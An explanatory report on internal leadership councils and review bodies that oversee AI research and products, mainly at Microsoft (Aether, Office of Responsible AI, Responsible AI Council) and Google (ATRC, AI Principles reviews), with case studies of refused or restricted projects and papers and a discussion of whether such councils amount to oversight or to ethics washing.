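# Internal leadership councils that review AI research: how they work and whether they oversee

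## What a leadership council is and what would count as oversight

A leadership council is a standing body inside a company in which senior staff from several functions, usually research, product and policy and often legal and security too, review the company's AI work. Some councils only advise on that work, while others make decisions about it. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) have each set up bodies of this kind under various names. Academic writers tend to say "ethics board" or "ethics committee", and their definitions vary in scope. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) includes any collective body that exists to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, whether its members are employees or outsiders. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) uses a narrower definition, a committee that develops standard processes for decisions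 and approves and monitors AI projects.

Leadership councils matter because AI companies do much of the work of checking advanced AI themselves. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with a frontier safety framework, a published set of rules for testing the developer's most capable models and for the safeguards required at each level of danger. Lawmakers in California and the European Union now build on these frameworks. Company staff still have to apply the rules, often as a launch date approaches, and people disagree about whether a council of senior staff restrains the company at that point or mainly reassures outsiders.

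### Where a council sits

In a simplified company, five groups of people handle a piece of AI work on its way up.

| Group | Who is in it | What it does in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Project team | Researchers, engineers, a product manager | Builds the model or product and brings it forward |
| Specialist safety team | Staff who test for dangerous abilities and try to break safeguards | Tests the work and writes up the risks |
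| Leadership council | Senior staff from research, product, policy and other functions | Reads the write-up, then recommends or decides |
| Chief executive | The head of the company, with other top executives | Accepts the council's view or overrides it |
| Board committee | Company directors, who sit above management | Oversees the executives, and in some companies can reverse their decision |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only one company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, got a high mark for having a risk committee at management level. The committee consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. It includes nobody from research or product, so it is closer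 to a committee of risk specialists than to a leadership council. The scores cover only published text, and a company may well have a council that its framework doesn't mention.

A council with advisory power can recommend what to do about a worrying report, but someone else decides, normally the chief executive. If the council has approval power, it can hold the work back until it agrees. An override is a decision that an executive or a board makes against the council's recommendation or without one.

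A council that can approve or reject research has more power than one that only advises, but the difference is smaller than it looks on paper. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal body's decisions legally binding, and senior management can disband such a body whenever it chooses. Approval power therefore lasts only as long as management is willing to keep it. The main deterrent to overriding the council is the risk that members will resign, staff will threaten to leave, or the press will report it.

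### How it differs from a panel of outside advisers

The members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI work outside the company, although the council's remit is about what one would expect of a leadership council. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) said that it would advise on product, research and policy decisions. The council had eight members at its launch in October 2025, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* (Becker's Behavioral Health). They are specialists in psychology, psychiatry and the way people use computers, from institutions such as Boston Children's Hospital, Georgia Tech and the University of Oxford. OpenAI still makes the decisions, and said that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

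The panel has had some effect on products. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), individual members helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager may be in distress, and their feedback shaped the tone of those messages. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI credited the council with contributing to another feature, which lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify when that adult may need support. OpenAI is describing its own advisers in both accounts, but the claims are modest and specific enough to be believable.

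Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a larger decision on X: ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder reported that he had not warned his own staff. The eight advisers unanimously warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way in. OpenAI continued the work anyway, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

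The company shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), employees had also objected by then, some investors saw little upside, engineers could not reliably filter out illegal material, and the age checker was misjudging roughly one user in ten. Outsiders cannot tell how much the advisers' warning contributed to the decision. The episode is still a clear example of power that is only advisory, because the company remained free to proceed after the advisers unanimously objected.

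Unlike most employees, outsiders can resign in public without much harm to their careers. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A company can also give outsiders binding power by contract. Meta has done this with its Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with such power when they wrote. But outsiders have to rely on what the company shows them, usually after a delay, whereas employees already know the people, the habits and the unfinished projects.

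### Why research, product and policy sit together

Suppose a new model gives some real help with dangerous chemistry in laboratory tests. The research lead knows the result and how far to trust the test. The product lead knows whether the release will let strangers upload files or will go only to vetted customers. Policy and legal staff can tell whether the result triggers a duty to notify a government. The council needs all of this to judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, and no single department has it. Even a council that includes all these departments may lack the expertise to review a particular case, as *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns about ethics committees. This is one reason councils rely so heavily on the specialist teams below them.

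The same mix also exposes the council's discussions to pressure from the launch schedule. A product lead whose targets depend on a spring launch has a reason to judge the residual risk acceptable by then. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) studied the product managers who run such projects day to day, through 25 interviews and a survey of about 300 people. Engineers and ethicists in earlier research had described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern is heard. The managers disagreed, and saw their job as upholding standards set by leaders above them. If senior product staff think the same way, a product lead on a council may defend the leadership's priorities when the council is meant to test them.

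Another problem is that every member of the council reports, directly or through one or two managers, to the chief executive who wants the launch. Schuett and colleagues note that employees have less protection from repercussions when they argue for unwelcome measures. Responsibility can also blur when a body has many members. Smith and colleagues found that a sense of diffused responsibility held product managers back from acting on ethical concerns. On a council, research and legal could each assume that the other has checked.

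### What comes before a council

Research plans are the earliest thing a council can examine, before much money or work has gone into them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could press for more safety research at this stage, or warn against improving a model's abilities faster than the methods for keeping it safe.

Publication review is a company's check of a research paper before its authors may submit or publish it. The safety argument for it is that some findings help people who want to do harm. But a company can use the same check to hold back a paper that is merely embarrassing, so a council with power over publication does not always benefit the public.

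More recently, reviews have begun to cover training and internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company before or without public release. A model can be stolen, or can damage the company's own systems, without reaching a customer. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards, and some of those safeguards apply while the model is still in training. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, not afterwards.

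Releases get the most attention. In a launch review, held before a model or product goes out, a council can do more than approve or reject. It can ask for a staged release, in which the company puts out a weaker version first and watches for misuse, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2. It can also ask the company to keep the model on the company's own servers, so that the company can screen customers and cut them off. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

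### Early warning or ethics washing

The argument for councils is that they can intervene before changes become expensive. A research plan can be changed in a meeting, but once the company has trained the model, the money is gone, and once an executive has announced the product, customers are waiting for it. Regulators and journalists usually get involved late in this process, while employees are there from the start. Schuett and colleagues add that when the stakes are catastrophic, an extra layer of defence is worth having even if it is imperfect, although they worry that other teams may check less carefully if they count on the board to catch mistakes. Bietti (2022), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, takes the failings of corporate ethics seriously but also warns of "ethics bashing", her name for imprecise criticism that falls into the opposite fallacy.

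Critics answer that councils are ethics washing, meaning that the company displays ethical procedures to the public without letting them constrain what it does. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) says companies do this to avoid public scrutiny and regulation that would force substantive concessions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics as a reputational asset, while product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships shape the real decisions. The examples most similar to a council come from Bietti, who describes companies hiring in-house philosophers with little power over policy and selecting employees who will not question the status quo.

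The sociological idea behind the charge does not assume bad faith. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observed that an organisation's formal structure, its chart of offices, posts and policies, often has little to do with its daily work. They argued that organisations build such structures to gain legitimacy. Society comes to expect a proper organisation to have certain departments and procedures, and one that adopts them gains support and resources whether or not they help with the work. When the procedures make the work less efficient, the organisation can loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The formal structure stays in place for people to see, and the work follows practical demands.

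A decoupled structure survives because few people look closely. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Managers and staff assume that everyone is acting in good faith, inspection becomes ceremonial, and outside bodies such as boards of trustees go along with it. Meyer and Rowan expected this most where results are hard to measure, and they included research and development units among their examples. Whether an AI model is safe enough is also very hard to measure. Yet they insisted that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", and they took no position on whether such arrangements do good overall.

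A council's members may therefore care a great deal about ethics and still sit on a decoupled body. Smith and colleagues locate ethics washing in the gap between policy and regular practice. In the research they review, closing that gap usually takes either outside pressure (regulation, audits, public scrutiny) or commitment from top management. A defender of councils could accept all of this and say that councils should be judged by whether the work changes.

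If the defenders' best argument is right, such changes are hard to see, because a project that a council fixes early and with little effort looks as if nothing was ever wrong with it. The absence of public vetoes is therefore only weak evidence against a council, though it isn't evidence in its favour either. The records that could settle the matter belong to the company.

### Five tests

A council that oversees should differ from a decorative one in ways that outsiders can at least partly observe.

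1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? Schuett and colleagues argue that a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. A council of employees will rarely have either protection in full, so smaller ones count, such as a rule that the board of directors must hear of any removal.

2. What must come before the council, and how early? "Must" is the important word. Axon's board had no say on the drones because the company never asked it. A council that first sees a model a week before launch can realistically ask for a delay or a few extra filters, and not for a different model.

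3. Who can override the council, and does anyone record the reasons? The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's leadership to lose its power to override the company's internal safety group altogether. A milder rule would let the chief executive overrule the council but only in writing, with a copy to the board of directors.

4. Has the council ever changed, delayed or stopped a piece of work? This is the most direct evidence and the scarcest. The erotica episode shows what usually spoils it, since several other pressures pushed the same way. The most convincing case would have a named project, a dated decision and no other obvious cause.

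5. Can anyone outside management check? A board committee might, or internal auditors, an outside auditor or a regulator. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit. The content of the check matters as much as its existence: an auditor who confirms only that the council met on schedule would pass a completely decoupled one.

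## Microsoft: an advisory committee, a rule-making office and an executive council

At Microsoft, several bodies share the work that another company might give to a single leadership council. The oldest is an advisory committee. A permanent office writes the rules and runs the reviews, and a council of executives meets four times a year to oversee the programme. The structure grew in stages, and some of the company's training material still describes an earlier version.

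Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, its president, founded the Aether Committee in 2016. The name is short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". According to *Aether Committee*, on Horvitz's website, he has chaired it, and its members come from across the company and have expertise in AI, ethics, law and policy. They recommend how Microsoft should develop and release AI but don't make the final decisions. Working groups with expert co-chairs do much of the work. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a statement from 2020, lists groups on sensitive uses, bias, explanations of AI decisions, reliability and safety, how people interact with AI, and engineering practice.

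In 2019 Aether helped to create the Office of Responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, now leads it as Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. The Office took over the reviews of sensitive cases that Aether had started. The Office and Aether's experts also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns Microsoft's broad AI principles into requirements for each project. The Office's staff also train employees and work on public policy, which includes helping to shape new laws on AI.

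Of the three bodies, the Responsible AI Council best fits the definition of a leadership council. It existed by May 2023, when Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) named Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, as its overseers. Microsoft describes it as a forum for research, policy and engineering. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a wider membership of corporate vice presidents from every area of the business, including sales.

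| Body | Members | Leader | Power | Reports to | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aether Committee (2016) | Experts in research, engineering, ethics, law and policy | Eric Horvitz | Advises | Senior leadership | Unclear |
| Office of Responsible AI (2019) | Full-time staff | Natasha Crampton | Writes the rules, runs reviews of sensitive cases | Board of directors, by Microsoft's account | Active |
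| Responsible AI Council (by 2023) | Corporate vice presidents | Brad Smith and Kevin Scott | Oversees progress, gives strategic guidance | Progress goes to a board committee | Active, meets quarterly |

Aether's position in 2026 is hard to establish. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) still listed it among the groups that carry out "critical functions" in managing AI risk. The 2026 account of who governs AI at the company covers the Council, the vice presidents, the network of advisers in product groups and the board committee, but does not mention Aether. The committee may well still meet, but Microsoft no longer presents it as a main part of the system, most of which Aether invented.

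Microsoft tells outside organisations in its training material that the Senior Leadership Team, the company's top executives, makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant cases, which places it above these three bodies. The board's role is less clear. According to one company account, the Office "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors", while the transparency reports describe regular contact between the responsible AI leaders and the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The directors on that committee hear about progress and offer guidance, which is useful but falls well short of reviewing the file on a disputed case.

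Microsoft said in 2025 that each vice president on the Council is the executive accountable for applying the rules in his or her own division. The members can therefore make their staff comply, but they are also in the awkward position of overseeing work for which they are themselves answerable. Scott, one of the Council's two leaders, is also the executive vice president of AI.

### A sensitive case from report to outcome

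Microsoft uses the term "sensitive use" for an AI system that could do serious harm to people. Aether's working group proposed the criteria in 2017, and they have changed little since. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could

- affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that sets priorities for health care might,
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, or
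- restrict human rights, as cameras that recognise people in public places might restrict the right to assemble.

Staff have to report such a system to the Office, whether they are engineers building a product or salespeople discussing a custom project with a customer.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a unit in an online training course, follows one real case through the process. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for three purposes. Police officers would use it to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, and prison staff would use it to speed up check-in and to confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. A Microsoft employee entered all three uses in the company's central reporting tool.

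The tool sends a report to the local Responsible AI Champ, an employee nominated by their division to advise colleagues on these questions in addition to a full-time job. The Champ gathers the facts with the Office and the team that wants the project, then works through a guided assessment of how the system would affect individuals and society. In the police case, the Champ also talked to the customer.

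The Champ then looks for precedent. If Microsoft has already settled a similar case, the Champ can reuse the earlier guidance without escalating the new case. This saves time, and it means that a refusal or a lenient decision affects more than the customer who prompted it, since the next salesperson with the same idea should get the same answer. Microsoft does not publish these precedents, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats large and small customers alike.

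According to the training unit, the Champ presents a case to the Sensitive Uses Working Group of the Aether Committee when no precedent exists or the case needs more expertise. All three police and prison uses went to this group. The full Aether Committee was above the group, and the Senior Leadership Team was above the committee. Aether's members often gave the executives several options, with the trade-offs of each, according to Eric Horvitz's website. An executive who chose the least cautious option would not strictly have overridden anyone, which is one reason overrides are hard to count.

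In the police case, the working group decided that Microsoft would not support the traffic stops, because neither the technology nor the arrangements around it were mature enough to limit the harm when the system misidentified someone. Microsoft cites research showing that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often, and that a mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest. The group allowed a proof of concept, or small trial version, for the two prison uses, with conditions. People had to keep control over the system, the customer had to train the staff who would use it and exchange feedback with Microsoft, and any other use had to be referred back to Microsoft first.

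This is good evidence that the process can change a deal. The group separated three requests that a salesperson would naturally have bundled, gave a reason for refusing one, and attached conditions to the other two that would have burdened the customer. It is the best example Microsoft offers of a council stopping a piece of work.

Microsoft names neither the agency nor the date, and its account leaves some doubt about who stopped the traffic-stop project. The working group had determined that the company would not support it. Microsoft then "explained the issues to the customer", and the customer decided not to pursue it. By this account, no executive had to turn away a customer who insisted, so the case shows little about what happens when reviewers reject a project that a large contract depends on.

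It also shows how an advisory group can have something close to approval power. The working group's formal job was to provide insight and recommendations, but its view decided the matter because nobody higher up objected. The strength of that power depends on how often someone higher up does object.

### How the process has changed since

The Office now runs these reviews through its Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, whose members have backgrounds in fields such as cybersecurity, product management, social science and law. For difficult cases, the team can consult a Sensitive Uses Panel, which adds specialists in human rights, privacy and security from the research, policy and engineering organisations. Microsoft says in its 2025 report that a review ends in requirements, often stricter than those in the Standard. "Requirements" is a stronger word than the training unit's "advice".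 If product teams treat the requirements as binding, the Office has gained approval power over much of what Aether could only advise on.

The Office also decides some questions in advance by keeping a list of "restricted uses", which Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines as uses under specific limits, typically on development or deployment. When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added restricted uses to match. The newest version of the Standard has a chapter on AI applications from other developers, which bars any deployment in a restricted category. A rule of this kind probably restrains a company better than a committee does, since a sales team cannot argue that its own customer is a special case. Its weakness is that the Office updates the list periodically and could shorten it.

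Reviews at Microsoft can start in the design phase. Its IT division, which has more than 80 AI projects under way, has teams register new systems in a central tool at that point, well before the fuller assessment that precedes release.

But the process depends heavily on what the project team enters. Over the past year the Office revised the rules that sort generative AI products by risk. Employees answer a small set of factual questions, and the tool assigns the requirements automatically. A team that may be in a hurry to launch therefore supplies the answers that determine how closely others review its product. Microsoft says it added quality control at the same time, but it does not give the error rate that the checks found.

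### What the figures count

The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, nearly a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026, the latest period Microsoft covers. Over 30% of these recent cases involved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) or similar features. Almost 30%, or roughly 130, were custom projects for customers. About a fifth of those projects were in health care and life sciences, and a tenth in financial services.

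Generative AI accounted for nearly 70% of the cases reviewed in 2023, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and for 77% in 2024. For 2025–26, Microsoft instead reported the share of cases involving agents, so there is no comparable figure for that period.

Launch reviews for generative AI products and features are a separate and larger stream. There were more than 1,300 in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day. The Council meets four times a year, so it can't be reading these files. It sets direction and follows progress, while the Office, the Champs and the experts they consult make the judgments on particular products. The evidence of whether the process restrains Microsoft therefore lies mainly in their work, and much less in that of the Council's executives.

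All of these numbers measure activity. The 2026 report doesn't count the cases that reviewers refused or restricted, or the times a product team or an executive rejected their advice. Microsoft has said repeatedly that it refuses some work. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported the company's statement that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, and Horvitz's website says that reviews led Microsoft to decline or limit particular customer deals. There is little reason to doubt these statements, but they don't show how many cases were involved.

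A refusal rate would need careful interpretation even if Microsoft published one. A low rate might mean that reviewers are too lenient, or equally that sales teams have learned what the Office will reject and no longer propose it, which would be a success. The number of overrides would be more informative, because frequent overrides would be a bad sign on almost any interpretation. Zero overrides would not be fully reassuring, however, since reviewers may avoid making recommendations they expect to be overridden. Customer confidentiality is a fair reason to withhold names, but it does not explain why Microsoft publishes no totals.

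The case studies lean the same way. The 2025 and 2026 reports describe four products that went through a sensitive uses review, and Microsoft released all four:

- Copilot Voice, a spoken version of the company's chat assistant. The product team added a check that blocks the system from drifting into a voice other than the ones on offer, to keep it from mimicking real people.
- Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. It is off by default, and a draft cannot enter a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and approved it.
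- Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's instructions already gave permission, and it refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance.
- Copilot Health, which answers health questions using a person's own records. It asks follow-up questions when a user leaves out important details, and it went first to a limited group of adults in the United States.

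These are real safeguards, and some of them make the product slower or more annoying to use, but it is hard to tell which ones the review caused. A competent team building a tool for radiologists would probably have let the doctor check the draft anyway. Smart Impression is still the clearest of the four examples, because Microsoft says outright that the product team added its safeguards to meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements.

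Independent auditors check part of the system. They have certified Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Copilot Health and several other products under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate is evidence that Microsoft has the processes it describes and applies them to these products, but it doesn't assess whether reviewers were right to approve a given product for release. In the past year Microsoft also revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. This could matter more for overrides, because an employee who saw executives disregard a review would now have a clearer way to report it.

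### The ethics team that Microsoft cut

In 2023 Microsoft cut a separate group, the ethics and society team. Fudzilla's *Microsoft fires those responsible for its AI ethics* reported that this left the company without a team to ensure its AI principles were closely tied to product design, although the Office of Responsible AI remained. Microsoft replied that it was committed to developing AI "safely and responsibly", was investing in the people and processes to do so, and had added people over the previous six years.

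The later numbers support the part of the reply about headcount, and the cut did not begin a general retreat from this work. In May 2023 the company announced more hiring for responsible AI. Nguyen (2024), in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, reported that the responsible AI staff grew from 350 to over 400 in the second half of 2023.

Still, headcount doesn't quite answer the criticism, which was about working alongside designers while they make their choices. That job is different from writing rules or reviewing finished designs. Microsoft can reasonably say that the Champs and the specialists in product teams now do it, and they are well placed to. But Microsoft describes the Champs' role as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing", and a Champ's career depends on the leaders who nominated him or her. Members of a separate team would have found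 it somewhat easier to take unpopular positions.

Microsoft removed the ethics and society team while saying that its commitment had not changed, so the same could happen to the surviving bodies. The Office is safer than that team was, mainly because Microsoft now relies on it to comply with the European Union's AI Act and other laws. Without the Office, Microsoft would still have those legal obligations but nobody to organise the response. Aether has no such protection, and Microsoft has faced no visible consequences as Aether has become less prominent in the company's descriptions of itself.

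### How far the process reaches research

Researchers were central to the structure from the start. Horvitz chaired Aether, and its working groups drew on Microsoft's research staff. Some of the researchers' influence as reviewers has come well before release, through what Aether calls Laser studies, in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on one emerging technology and give the results to senior leaders. They studied GPT-4, the OpenAI language model, and GitHub Copilot, a tool that helps programmers write code, before either was generally available. According to Horvitz's website, the product teams received guidance months before release, including recommendations for safeguards and further research.

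Defenders of councils have this sort of early work in mind. But Horvitz is describing his own committee, and he does not identify any recommendation that a product team followed or ignored.

The reviewers also assess the work of Microsoft's own scientists. The Sensitive Uses team received more cases on AI for scientific research in 2024 than in any earlier year. One project in this field was MatterGen, a generative model that proposes new materials for things like batteries and magnets. Such a tool might also help someone design dangerous materials, and its possible uses are too many to list in advance. Microsoft says that in such cases reviewers usually build a detailed threat model, which describes who might misuse the work and how, and then use it to design safeguards for the research and any later release.

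Since 2025 the Office has run an Emerging Technologies programme for abilities that its rules do not yet cover, such as an assistant's memory of past conversations or an agent's control of a computer. Staff give development teams early guidance, which can later become part of the Standard. Microsoft has made a stronger promise about its most capable models. It told the OECD that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development as well as deployment until safeguards are adequate. Unlike most of the sensitive uses process, this commitment applies to work still in the laboratory.

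The rules cover research least well when it leads to a paper rather than a product. All three criteria concern what an AI system might do to people once somebody uses or misuses it. Fara-7B, a small model for operating a computer, falls easily within the rules because Microsoft released the model itself, and the company lists it among its examples of pre-release checks. A paper explaining how to strip the safeguards from other companies' models could do as much harm but would not obviously count as a sensitive use.

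## Google: reviewing projects and papers against the AI Principles

Any Google employee can request an AI Principles review of a research paper on the same terms as a product or partnership, and reviewers also look for risky papers in progress. A leadership council of senior executives decides the hardest cases and can stop a project. But Google also checks papers to prevent leaked secrets and bad publicity, and its best-known dispute over AI ethics was about a paper.

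Google published the AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used the company's algorithms to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2025) traced the Principles' limits on weapons and surveillance to those protests. The 2018 text had seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and upholding "high standards of scientific excellence". It also listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights, and anything likely to cause overall harm. Google allowed itself an exception to the last where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

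### From a request to a ruling

Six months after publishing the Principles, Google described three groups of reviewers. A responsible innovation team did the daily work and the first assessments. It included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies. A council of senior executives, which Google later called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), handled the hardest cases.

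Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes the review process. A review starts when an employee requests one or when the central team spots a project with heightened risk. Reviewers work out which principles apply and look for similar cases in a library of past decisions. They consult specialists about safeguards, and the project team changes its plans. The central team usually decides how to proceed, and the agreed safeguards go into the development plan once leadership approves them. If the problem could affect several products, the executives decide, and their ruling can become a precedent.

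The ATRC has approval power because it can significantly change a project or stop it. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes the council's members as senior product, research and business executives who serve in rotation. Reuters reported that it had more than a dozen members, in an article Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). According to TechNet's biography *Kent Walker*, Walker oversaw the creation of the Principles and then became the council's chair. He is Google's president of global affairs and oversees its legal and government relations teams.

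In 2022 Google moved the responsible innovation team into its compliance office, which is part of global affairs. If Walker still chaired the council by then, the same executive oversaw both the team that prepared the cases and the council that ruled on them. Dave (2024) reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that some members of the team feared the move would shift their work towards protecting Google and away from preventing harm to consumers.

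The process was weakest at the start. According to Dave, most teams did not have to seek an AI Principles review, although every project had to pass a privacy review. Microsoft, by contrast, requires staff to report sensitive uses. If a Google team with a risky project didn't ask for a review, the central team had to find the project on its own, with about 30 people covering the whole company in early 2024.

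Google carried out more than 100 reviews in the first six months and over 500 in 2023. It has said less about their outcomes. In 2018, it said that most cases fitted the Principles but that it had held off in "a small number" of product cases. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says that most reviews that year led to approval for launch, provided the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. Neither statement gives a refusal rate.

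### What the reviewers held back

Google has been more forthcoming than Microsoft about particular refusals.

| Work | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose face recognition service (2018) | ATRC, on a proposal from Google Cloud | No launch |
| AI for judging creditworthiness (2019–2020) | Google Cloud's own committees | Development paused |
| Text-to-speech models (by 2020) | ATRC | No open-source release |
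| New services that read emotions (2020) | ATRC | Held back |
| Large language models (2021) | ATRC | Research may continue "cautiously"; no launch without a full review |
| Imagen, an image generator (2022) | Google, after an AI Principles review | No public release without further safeguards |

Customers in several industries had asked Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies, for face recognition. Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer a general service that any customer could build into its own software, and the ATRC agreed. The council did not have to overrule anyone, because the proposal came from Cloud, which would have earned the money.

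The council also told the team to look at narrower uses, and one of these became Celebrity Recognition, a tool that helps media companies search their archives for famous people. Google hired the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess the tool's effect on human rights. BSR warned that customers could use it for surveillance. On BSR's advice, the product team limited access to vetted customers, defined "celebrity" narrowly and let celebrities opt out. Customers cannot add other faces, even for private use. The ATRC then approved the release. These limits made the tool less useful to anyone who wanted general face recognition, so the review did more than approve what the sales side already wanted.

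The credit decision is a harder test, because more money was at stake. According to Reuters, Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold. In September 2020 a financial company asked it for help deciding whom to lend to. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers discussed the request for weeks and in October voted unanimously against it. The committee concluded that a system that learned from past lending would risk repeating past discrimination, and it stopped all similar deals as well.

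This case is close to ideal evidence for a review body because it includes a specific request, a dated vote and a strong commercial reason to say yes. However, the account relies on interviews with Google's own ethics staff. The committee also told salespeople that Cloud still hoped to build credit products once research on unfair bias had advanced enough. The decision was therefore an indefinite pause, and Google said in 2021 that it was still in force.

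The emotion ruling became a precedent for reviewing an older product. In 2020 the ATRC held back new services, partly because people in different cultures associate the same facial cues with different feelings. The next year a Cloud committee began reviewing a product that had sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015, even though nobody had asked the council to rule on it.

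By 2022, reviewers also faced pressure from competitors' releases. They saw that Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could produce deepfakes, or realistic fake images of real people. Google therefore blocked pictures of people even in internal tests. This disappointed staff who tried the model, especially because other companies' models allowed such pictures. Researchers then showed that existing software could filter out photorealistic faces, and Google relaxed the rule for pictures without such faces. It still did not release Imagen to the public, partly because the model tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to gender stereotypes.

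After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google responded in 2023 with its own chatbot, Bard. The responsible innovation team reviewed Bard, as the ATRC's 2021 ruling on language models required. According to Dave, the review led Google to limit the chatbot's use of personal pronouns so that users would be less likely to treat it as human. This changed the product, but it was a small matter compared with whether to launch it.

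In January 2024 Jen Gennai left as leader of the team she had founded, and Google moved 90% of the team's staff to the department that fights abuse of Google's services. Google said this would "strengthen and scale" the work but would not explain how it would handle reviews. By then a separate council at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had taken over the ethical review of Google's most advanced models. More recently Google has been moving a 90-person responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics worry that the team will lose independence and access to the people whose work it checks, a concern similar to one raised in 2022.

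### The outside council that lasted about a week

Google had planned an outside counterpart to the group of executives. In March 2019 it named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would consider some of the hardest questions under the Principles, such as face recognition. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the members included a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions.

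Google ended the council on 4 April, before it got that far, and said it was "going back to the drawing board". ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reports that one member's social views, which critics described as anti-LGBTQ, had led to a resignation and pressure from employees. Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019) quotes Ben Wagner, an AI researcher who called this kind of initiative "ethics-washing", as saying that ethics takes more than a board "without an institutional framework to provide for accountability".

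Wagner's complaint applies at least as strongly to the internal council, the ATRC. The external council would only have advised Google, but it would have discussed the same sort of cases, and the public would have seen a summary. Without it, Google consulted outside experts, such as BSR, on individual projects that it chose itself. Employees could object to the external council's members because Google had published their names, whereas Google's progress reports describe the ATRC's members only by type of job.

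### How a paper gets cleared

Some of Google's early paper reviews were straightforward safety work. In one case, researchers had found a way to adapt a text-to-speech system to a new voice with much less data than before. The method could help people who had lost their voices, but it could also help someone impersonate another person. Reviewers judged that the paper posed limited risk because the method needed good recordings and listeners could still tell the synthetic voice from the real one. They allowed publication, according to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), but Google did not release the code or the models.

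Reviewers did much the same in 2020 with a paper on five ways to fool a deepfake detector. A Google researcher had written it with colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and asked for the review. The paper appeared at a conference because it could help others build more robust detectors, but Google withheld the model. In both cases the restriction protected people outside the company while still letting other scientists read the findings.

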